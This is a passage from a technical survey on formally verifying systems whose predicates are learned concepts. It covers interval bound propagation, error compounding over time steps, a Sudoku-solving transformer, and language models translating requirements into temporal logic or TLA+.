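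Recovering a formula from its vector is also difficult, partly because formulas with the same meaning have the same vector. Candussio and colleagues trained a Transformer to do this on 78,000 random formulas, with a vocabulary of 35 symbols. They compared it with searching a database of millions of formulas for the nearest vector. The table shows, for 3,000 test formulas, the share of signals that satisfy either the original or the recovered formula but not both.

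| Method | Median | Upper quartile | Worst 1% begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 9.1% | 18.0% | 48.3% |
| Transformer, 24,000 training steps | 4.2% | 13.5% | 75.7% |
| Transformer, 48,000 training steps | 2.7% | 10.9% | 66.3% |

The Transformer is typically much better than the database, and its formulas are often shorter than the originals, but its worst errors are larger. For one formula in a hundred, it returned a formula that disagrees with the original on about two thirds of signals or more, making it closer to the original's negation than to the original.

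Such errors do less harm here than in the other systems, because the output is an explicit formula that a tool can test. Candussio and colleagues used such tests to find formulas that distinguish normal signals from faulty ones. An optimiser proposes a vector, the Transformer turns it into a formula, and a program measures how well the formula separates the two groups, which guides the next proposal. On four data sets, the larger Transformer with the longer training found formulas that classified at least 90% of signals correctly on average. Some were very simple, such as □(x₂ ≥ −8.142) for data on robot failures. The method works because its predicates are inequalities on sensor readings, and it has no equivalent for a predicate such as "pedestrian".

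### What synthesis would still need

The systems differ in where the logic operates and in what gives a concept its meaning.

| System | What the connectives act on | What fixes a concept's meaning | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspec | Truth values of comparisons | CLIP's vectors for captions | Verifying a classifier's last layer over a region |
| Embedding Temporal Logic, 2025 | Scores from distances | Target pictures, an encoder and a threshold | Planning |
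| Embedding Temporal Logic, 2026 | Scores from distances | The same, with the threshold fitted to labelled runs | Monitoring |
| RepV | Truth values in the model checker, during training only | The robot's functions in training, a language model in use | Judging finished plans |
| Formula vectors | Scores on signals | Measured quantities | Finding a formula that fits data |

None of them needs an embedding that represents "and" or "not". Once trained, RepV does not apply connectives, because the interpreter processes the whole rule as a sentence.

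The planner based on Embedding Temporal Logic comes closest to synthesis but falls well short of it. A synthesised controller has to work whatever the pedestrians do, whereas the planner evaluates a limited number of action sequences and predicts one future for each. Synthesis also needs a search that either finds a controller or establishes that none exists. The planner's search can't establish this, because a controller may exist even if none of the sequences it evaluates satisfies the formula, as the cosine planner's failure with the two rooms illustrates.

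Such a search also needs a sound abstract step, which gives every combination of predicates that could be true after each action. A world model predicts a single vector, and Kapoor and colleagues give no bound on its error. RepV's model checker does use a full transition system, but people supplied that system, and in it "pedestrian" is true whenever pedestrian_observed() returns true. The proof does not cover whether the robot's camera detects the pedestrian.

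Finally, synthesis needs a way to improve the predicates when an attempt fails. Predicate abstraction does this by replaying counterexamples on the real system. Conspec produces counterexamples, but each is a vector of 512 numbers that may not correspond to any image. Without an image to give the classifier, the tool cannot replay the counterexample to check whether it reveals a real fault or the need for another predicate.

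## What a proof about a learned concept guarantees

A proof about a learned concept can fail to establish the intended specification. Suppose the specification requires a car to brake whenever an image shows a pedestrian. A tool might prove only that the car brakes whenever a learned predicate detects one.

The proof may not cover everything the network can compute from the images in P, which leaves a coverage gap. Q may also contain images missing from P, such as one of a pedestrian in a dark coat at night, which leaves a meaning gap. Closing the coverage gap does not close the meaning gap, because a car that brakes for every image in P can still hit the pedestrian in the dark coat.

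### Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

Verifiers use abstract interpretation to cover every input in a chosen set X. PyRAT, which Lemesle and colleagues describe, starts with a description of X and applies a sound abstract version of each layer in turn. The final description covers every output the network can produce on X. If all those outputs are acceptable, the specification holds on X.

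With intervals, three rules are enough for a simple network:

- To add [a, b] and [c, d], add the lower ends and the upper ends, which gives [a + c, b + d].
- To multiply an interval by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative.
- The usual nonlinear step, max(0, x), turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y − 1), where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 3. Then 2x lies in [2, 4] and −y lies in [−3, 0]. Adding these and subtracting 1 gives [−2, 3], and taking the maximum with 0 gives [0, 3]. These bounds are exact because the neuron's output can reach both 0 and 3.

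Interval analysis can lose precision when a layer combines neurons that share inputs. Suppose a second neuron computes max(0, 2x − y), which lies in [0, 4], and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The interval rules give [0, 4] − [0, 3] = [−3, 4], but the real output always lies between 0 and 1 because the two neurons' outputs rise and fall together. The output therefore never exceeds 2, but intervals cannot prove this specification, and PyRAT would return "unknown".

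More precise descriptions preserve such relations. A zonotope represents x as 1.5 + 0.5e₁ and y as 1.5 + 1.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Before the nonlinear step, the neurons contain 0.5 + e₁ − 1.5e₂ and 1.5 + e₁ − 1.5e₂, so the second is always exactly 1 more than the first. The tool still has to approximate the nonlinear step. It can also tighten the bounds by splitting X into smaller pieces and analysing each one, but this takes longer.

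Some loss is hard to avoid, because no known method computes the exact set of outputs quickly in every case. Lemesle and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for networks whose only nonlinear step is max(0, x). Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University put the current limit for verification at about 100 million parameters, according to *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), the report of a research meeting in Shonan, Japan. The version of Gemma 3 whose factuality direction flipped has 270 times as many. Johnson's figure is a rough guide, since the difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of X. Most work so far has been on image classifiers, and he suggested small open language models, such as one with 135 million parameters, as the next target.

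### Proofs that leave the meaning open

For images, verifiers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same label to an image x₀ and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. This property can be stated without defining "pedestrian", and a tool can sometimes prove it completely. But if the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, the proof may establish only that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

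A tool could prove the same kind of property for a concept direction. A linear probe is one more layer, so the tool can bound w·h and show that it stays above the threshold t for every image near x₀. The proof would rule out attacks that change the pixels slightly, but it would not show that the probe detects pedestrians. It would also cover only one small neighbourhood, which probably excludes an image of the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

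Both gaps can close when a complete specification already exists and the inputs are physical measurements. For the aircraft collision-avoidance network, Lemesle and colleagues mention a table of the permitted advice for every situation, and the specification requires the network's advice to always match the table. Nobody has such a table for images. As Lemesle and colleagues observe, the correct classification of every image is what people train the network to find.

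### Errors over a hundred steps

A temporal specification refers to many time steps, and a predicate can be wrong at any of them. If it is right with probability p at each step and its errors are independent, it is right at all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

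A predicate that is right 99% of the time is therefore right at every step in only about 37% of 100-step runs. If a specification uses five such predicates, all five are right at every step in fewer than 1% of those runs.

An error in a predicate does not always change the verdict on a formula. For example, □(pedestrian → ◇ stopped) still requires the car to stop if the predicate misses a pedestrian in one frame but detects the same pedestrian in the next. The table gives the share of runs in which the predicates are correct at every step, so the verdict can be right more often than that. But a proof that assumes correct predicates applies only to those runs.

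Independence is also a poor assumption for a camera, because consecutive frames look alike. Suppose the predicate has a 1% error rate, and the frames come in blocks of ten, with the predicate either right or wrong for a whole block. A run of 100 frames then has only ten chances of error, and about 90% of runs have no errors. In the other runs, the predicate is wrong for at least ten frames in a row, which is probably more dangerous than a few isolated misses. Without any assumption about how errors are related, the chance of at least one error in n steps can be as high as n times the error rate, which is 100% for 100 steps at a 1% error rate.

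### What statistical guarantees add

A statistical guarantee bounds how often a predicate is wrong. The bound can cover a whole run, as with the calibrated thresholds in Embedding Temporal Logic, so the error doesn't have to be multiplied over the steps. It can also be combined with a proof. If the predicates are right throughout at least 95% of runs, and a proof shows that the controller obeys the specification whenever they are right, then the specification holds in at least 95% of runs.

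For many systems, 95% is far too low, and establishing a higher figure takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer must observe about three million runs without a failure.

These figures also depend on the conditions in which the engineer collected the data. Suppose 90% of the test images are from daytime, when the predicate misses 0.1% of pedestrians, and 10% are from night, when it misses 9.1%. The overall miss rate is 1%. If the car then drives only at night, the rate is 9.1%, although the predicate has not changed. If its errors are independent, the predicate would then be right at every step in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of 100 steps.

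Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibrated thresholds from formal guarantees in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for systems such as self-driving cars and drones. They point out that a change in conditions can invalidate the calibration behind a threshold even if it doesn't immediately make the system unsafe. They propose that each component should specify the conditions under which its outputs are reliable and output "unknown" outside them. This helps only if the component can detect that conditions have changed.

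An attacker with access to the network can follow gradients to find rare adversarial images that random testing misses. A proof of local robustness covers any such image within distance ε of the original image, because it holds for every image in that neighbourhood.

### Learned predicates under occlusion and attack

A predicate can be fairly accurate on average but fail badly for one concept. In *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, a set of slides from SRI International, Jha gives the accuracy of a standard image classifier on partly hidden objects.

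| Occlusion | All objects | People | Motorcycles | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 92.4% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 91.0% | 20.9% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 94.9% | 12.5% | 2.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than 10 points, but the classifier almost stopped recognising bicycles, which barely affect the average because they make up only about 1% of the objects. Accuracy on people rose slightly, perhaps only because the classifier labelled more of the hidden objects as people. SRI's own system, which checks what it recognises against the surrounding scene, did better, but its accuracy on bicycles still fell from 66.3% to 31.4%.

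Jha also tested comparisons of the kind Conspec uses on adversarial pictures of trucks. "Wheels > tail", "wheels > floppy ears" and "metallic > long snout" all turned out not to be robust. The slides show this with heat maps but give no numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The altered picture still shows a truck, but the alteration may have moved the network's vector close to those of dogs. The predicate may then describe the vector correctly but not the picture, as with the plane that the ResNet misclassified as a ship. If a specification is about trucks on a road, such a predicate gives the wrong answer exactly when the network does.

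There is little evidence on deliberate attacks against concept directions, but these directions may fail without an attack. The factuality direction in Gemma 3 inverted during ordinary role-play, and adding the word "the" to a prompt disturbed the direction for "left of" in a small image generator.

### A network whose abstraction is fixed in advance

Davis and colleagues' Sudoku solver, the Lattice Deduction Transformer, avoids the meaning gap by design. Each value in its state between steps stands for a statement such as "the top left cell can still be a 5", so nobody needs a probe to find out what the value means.

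The theory of abstract interpretation also defines the best possible deduction from such a state. If a is the current state and S is the set of the puzzle's solutions, it is

α(γ(a) ∩ S)

This deduction keeps a digit in a cell only if some solution that fits the state has that digit there. For example, a puzzle might have two cells, where the first can be 1 or 2, the second can be 1, 2 or 3, and the only solutions are (1, 2) and (2, 3). The deduction removes 1 from the second cell and keeps everything else. The new state still allows both solutions, but it is imprecise. It does not record how the cells depend on each other, so it also allows (1, 3), which is not a solution.

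The transformer learns to approximate this deduction from solved puzzles. When it solves a new one, each step works as follows:

1. The network gives every remaining digit a confidence, and the program removes digits that score below about 0.1.
2. If some cell has no digits left, or the network signals a conflict, the attempt ends and another one begins.
3. If every cell has exactly one digit, the program returns the grid as its answer.
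4. Otherwise the program picks an undecided cell at random, fills in the digit that the network prefers, and starts the next step.

Some properties hold by construction. A removed digit never returns within an attempt, and each guess settles another cell, so an attempt ends after at most 81 guesses. The system can also run out of time and give no answer. But nothing guarantees that the network removes only wrong digits. Training penalizes removing a correct digit eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong one, so this error is rare but still possible. The design therefore closes the meaning gap but leaves the coverage gap open, whereas a proof of local robustness does the opposite.

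Davis and colleagues also tested the system on mazes and on "snowflake" Sudoku, whose puzzles consist of a varying number of hexagons.

| Test | Solved | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 99.988% | 0.0003% | 0.012% |
| Snowflake, same sizes as in training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Snowflake, trained on 6–8 hexagons, tested on 9–10 | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Snowflake, trained on 4–6 hexagons, tested on 7–10 | 77.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% |
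| Mazes | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

The fourth row is a clear case of distribution shift. The puzzle's rules and the meaning of each value in the state are unchanged, but about one answer in six is wrong. In more than half of its failures on these puzzles, the system gave a wrong answer instead of none.

Even on ordinary Sudoku, the low error rate depended on details of the training. When the researchers trained without rotated and relabelled copies of the puzzles, 3.5% of the answers were wrong. Doubling the training length raised the number of wrong answers from 4 to 282 in about 1.27 million. Allowing more search solved more puzzles but also raised the error rate from about 1 to 10 per million.

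For Sudoku, a few lines of code could catch these errors by checking the finished grid against the rules. Davis and colleagues used the network itself for this check because they wanted to measure how sound it is. With an outside check, the system would return no answer instead of a wrong one. No comparable check exists for "pedestrian". The system also did poorly on ARC puzzles, where the solver has to infer a new rule each time. A simple version reached only about 36%, and searching longer did not help because the network's conflict signal had become unreliable.

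### Translating text into logic

Another approach is to have a language model translate a text into a logical formula, instead of using learned vectors as predicates. An exact tool then works with the formula. The formula's connectives are explicit, so they obey all the logical laws for them, but the formula may not match the text.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates technical requirements into temporal logic. A language model first rewrites the requirement in a restricted form of English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and a fixed program converts this to a formula. A checker then rejects formulas that no run can satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies. After training on more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, the system produced outputs that passed this check 86% of the time, but only 28% of its outputs were equivalent to the reference formula.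 So at most a third of the formulas that passed were equivalent to the reference.

The check is weak because a wrong formula is usually neither impossible to satisfy nor trivially true. For example, "After detecting an obstacle, the sensor must eventually calibrate" might become □(obstacle → ◇ calibrated) or, by mistake, □(calibrated → ◇ obstacle), and both pass. Still, rewarding the model during training for passing the check improved equivalence by more than 30% in relative terms.

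In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on writing whole system descriptions in TLA+, a formal language that Amazon has used since 2011 to verify its cloud services. The models worked from natural-language comments, and the test set contained 26 specifications. With the best prompting method for each stage, 26.6% of the outputs passed the parser and 8.6% passed the model checker.

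These figures are averages over 25 open-weight models, and the best individual models did far better, with 92.3% past the parser and 53.8% past the model checker. Three of the four prompting methods scored zero in the model checker, but Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to problems such as missing modules and conflicting directories. The researchers tried the proprietary models with only one prompting method. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. Even a specification that passes the model checker may not describe the intended system.

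In reactive synthesis, the task is to build a controller that satisfies a given formula. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares language models with ltlsynt, a conventional synthesis tool, on 433 solvable problems.

| System | Problems solved | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 396 | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5, one attempt per problem | 229 | 107 seconds |
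| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, repeated attempts for 10 minutes | 50 | 165 seconds |

A separate model checker confirmed 354 of ltlsynt's solutions and ran out of time on the other 42. The language models' figures include only confirmed solutions. GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 72 problems, so it might have solved more with several attempts or a higher token limit. GPT-5 also solved a few problems that ltlsynt could not.

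A mistake by the language model does little harm here because people supplied the formulas and the model checker tests each controller against them. The checker caught all 40 of the GPT-5 controllers that violated their formulas. When a language model also writes the formula, the checker has nothing independent to compare the formula with.

### What the solver cannot check

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequent-Prover* that a solver checks only the formula it receives, so it may return a valid result for the wrong problem. They trained language models to write problems in a form that Z3, a widely used solver, can process. To test whether a claim follows from some premises, the model adds the negation of the claim to the premises, and Z3 checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they cannot, the claim follows.

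If the model translates the premises so badly that they contradict each other, every claim seems to follow under this test, because the premises cannot all be true whatever one adds to them. A careful procedure therefore first checks that the premises can all be true together. But that check would not detect a missing premise, or one that the model has reversed from "every dog is an animal" to "every animal is a dog".

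Training raised the share of correct answers from a model with 4 billion parameters from 85.6% to 97.0% over 37 sets of problems, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. These figures come from comparing final answers with known ones, so they do not directly measure whether the formulas were faithful. Many of the tasks were multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly with a poor formula.

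Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, try to check the translation itself. A hand-written grammar of English produces possible logical readings of a sentence without using a language model. Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The system gives no verdict if the search is incomplete or the grammar cannot handle the sentence. The verdicts it gave were almost always right.

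Accepting several readings is necessary because many sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that they all read the same one. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. Comparing a translation with a single reference, as Quansah and Bonnah do, may therefore underestimate its quality.

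The certificate assumes that a person would accept every reading the grammar produces, and it establishes only that the formula matches one of those readings. An engineer who writes "every sensor reports to a controller" may mean that all the sensors share one controller, but the system would also certify the formula in which each has its own. Translation can settle the connectives and quantifiers, but the meaning gap remains for the predicates, because something still has to decide which images "pedestrian" applies to.

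### Where researchers see the main obstacles

The participants at the Shonan meeting in March 2026 identified the lack of good specifications as a major obstacle. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson report that "avoid collisions", for example, is far too weak as a requirement for a self-driving car. For a language model, it may be unclear what counts as correct behaviour in the first place. The other obstacles they list are:

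- Verification does not scale to realistic perception systems, and proofs about single components often miss what matters for the whole system.
- Researchers do not understand well how to combine generation by language models with formal checking. A verifier usually returns only "right" or "wrong", which gives a model little to learn from.
- Text lacks the basic definitions that verification needs, including a formal meaning for tokens and a distance between embeddings that respects meaning.
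- Standards for AI components are immature, and human operators need better evidence about when to take over.

Local robustness for images relies on a distance between pixel values, and a small enough change in those values leaves the picture looking the same. Adding "not" to a sentence, however, can reverse its meaning while moving its embedding very little. If a proof about a learned concept covers all the vectors near a sentence's embedding, it could therefore cover sentences with opposite meanings.

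Zheng and colleagues also begin their agenda with specifications. Their next challenge is the meaning gap on a larger scale. If a perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene, all later reasoning can be formally correct but apply to a scene without the pedestrian. The remaining two challenges are combining evidence from different components and keeping a safety case valid as models and conditions change. The agreement between the two lists is not independent evidence, because the agenda builds on the meeting and has many of the same authors.

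They want learned components to pass on their uncertainty as well as their conclusions. An example from Jha shows why. One model's output is that a person in military gear is about to take a shot, meaning a photograph, while another gives only a 30% probability that the person is holding a gun. If the next component receives only the words "shot" and "gun", it may infer that the person is a threat, and each step of that inference could be logically valid.

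Neither document predicts that anyone will verify a large general-purpose model soon. Both favour narrower targets, such as small filter models and code translation, where a tool can check the result. For complete systems, Zheng and colleagues recommend a design in which a learned controller drives the car and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when a safety condition fails. Engineers then have less to prove about the learned controller, but the monitor still has to detect the danger. The guarantee can be strong if the safety condition is a minimum distance measured by a reliable sensor, but a monitor that depends on the same learned "pedestrian" predicate will also miss the pedestrian in the dark coat.
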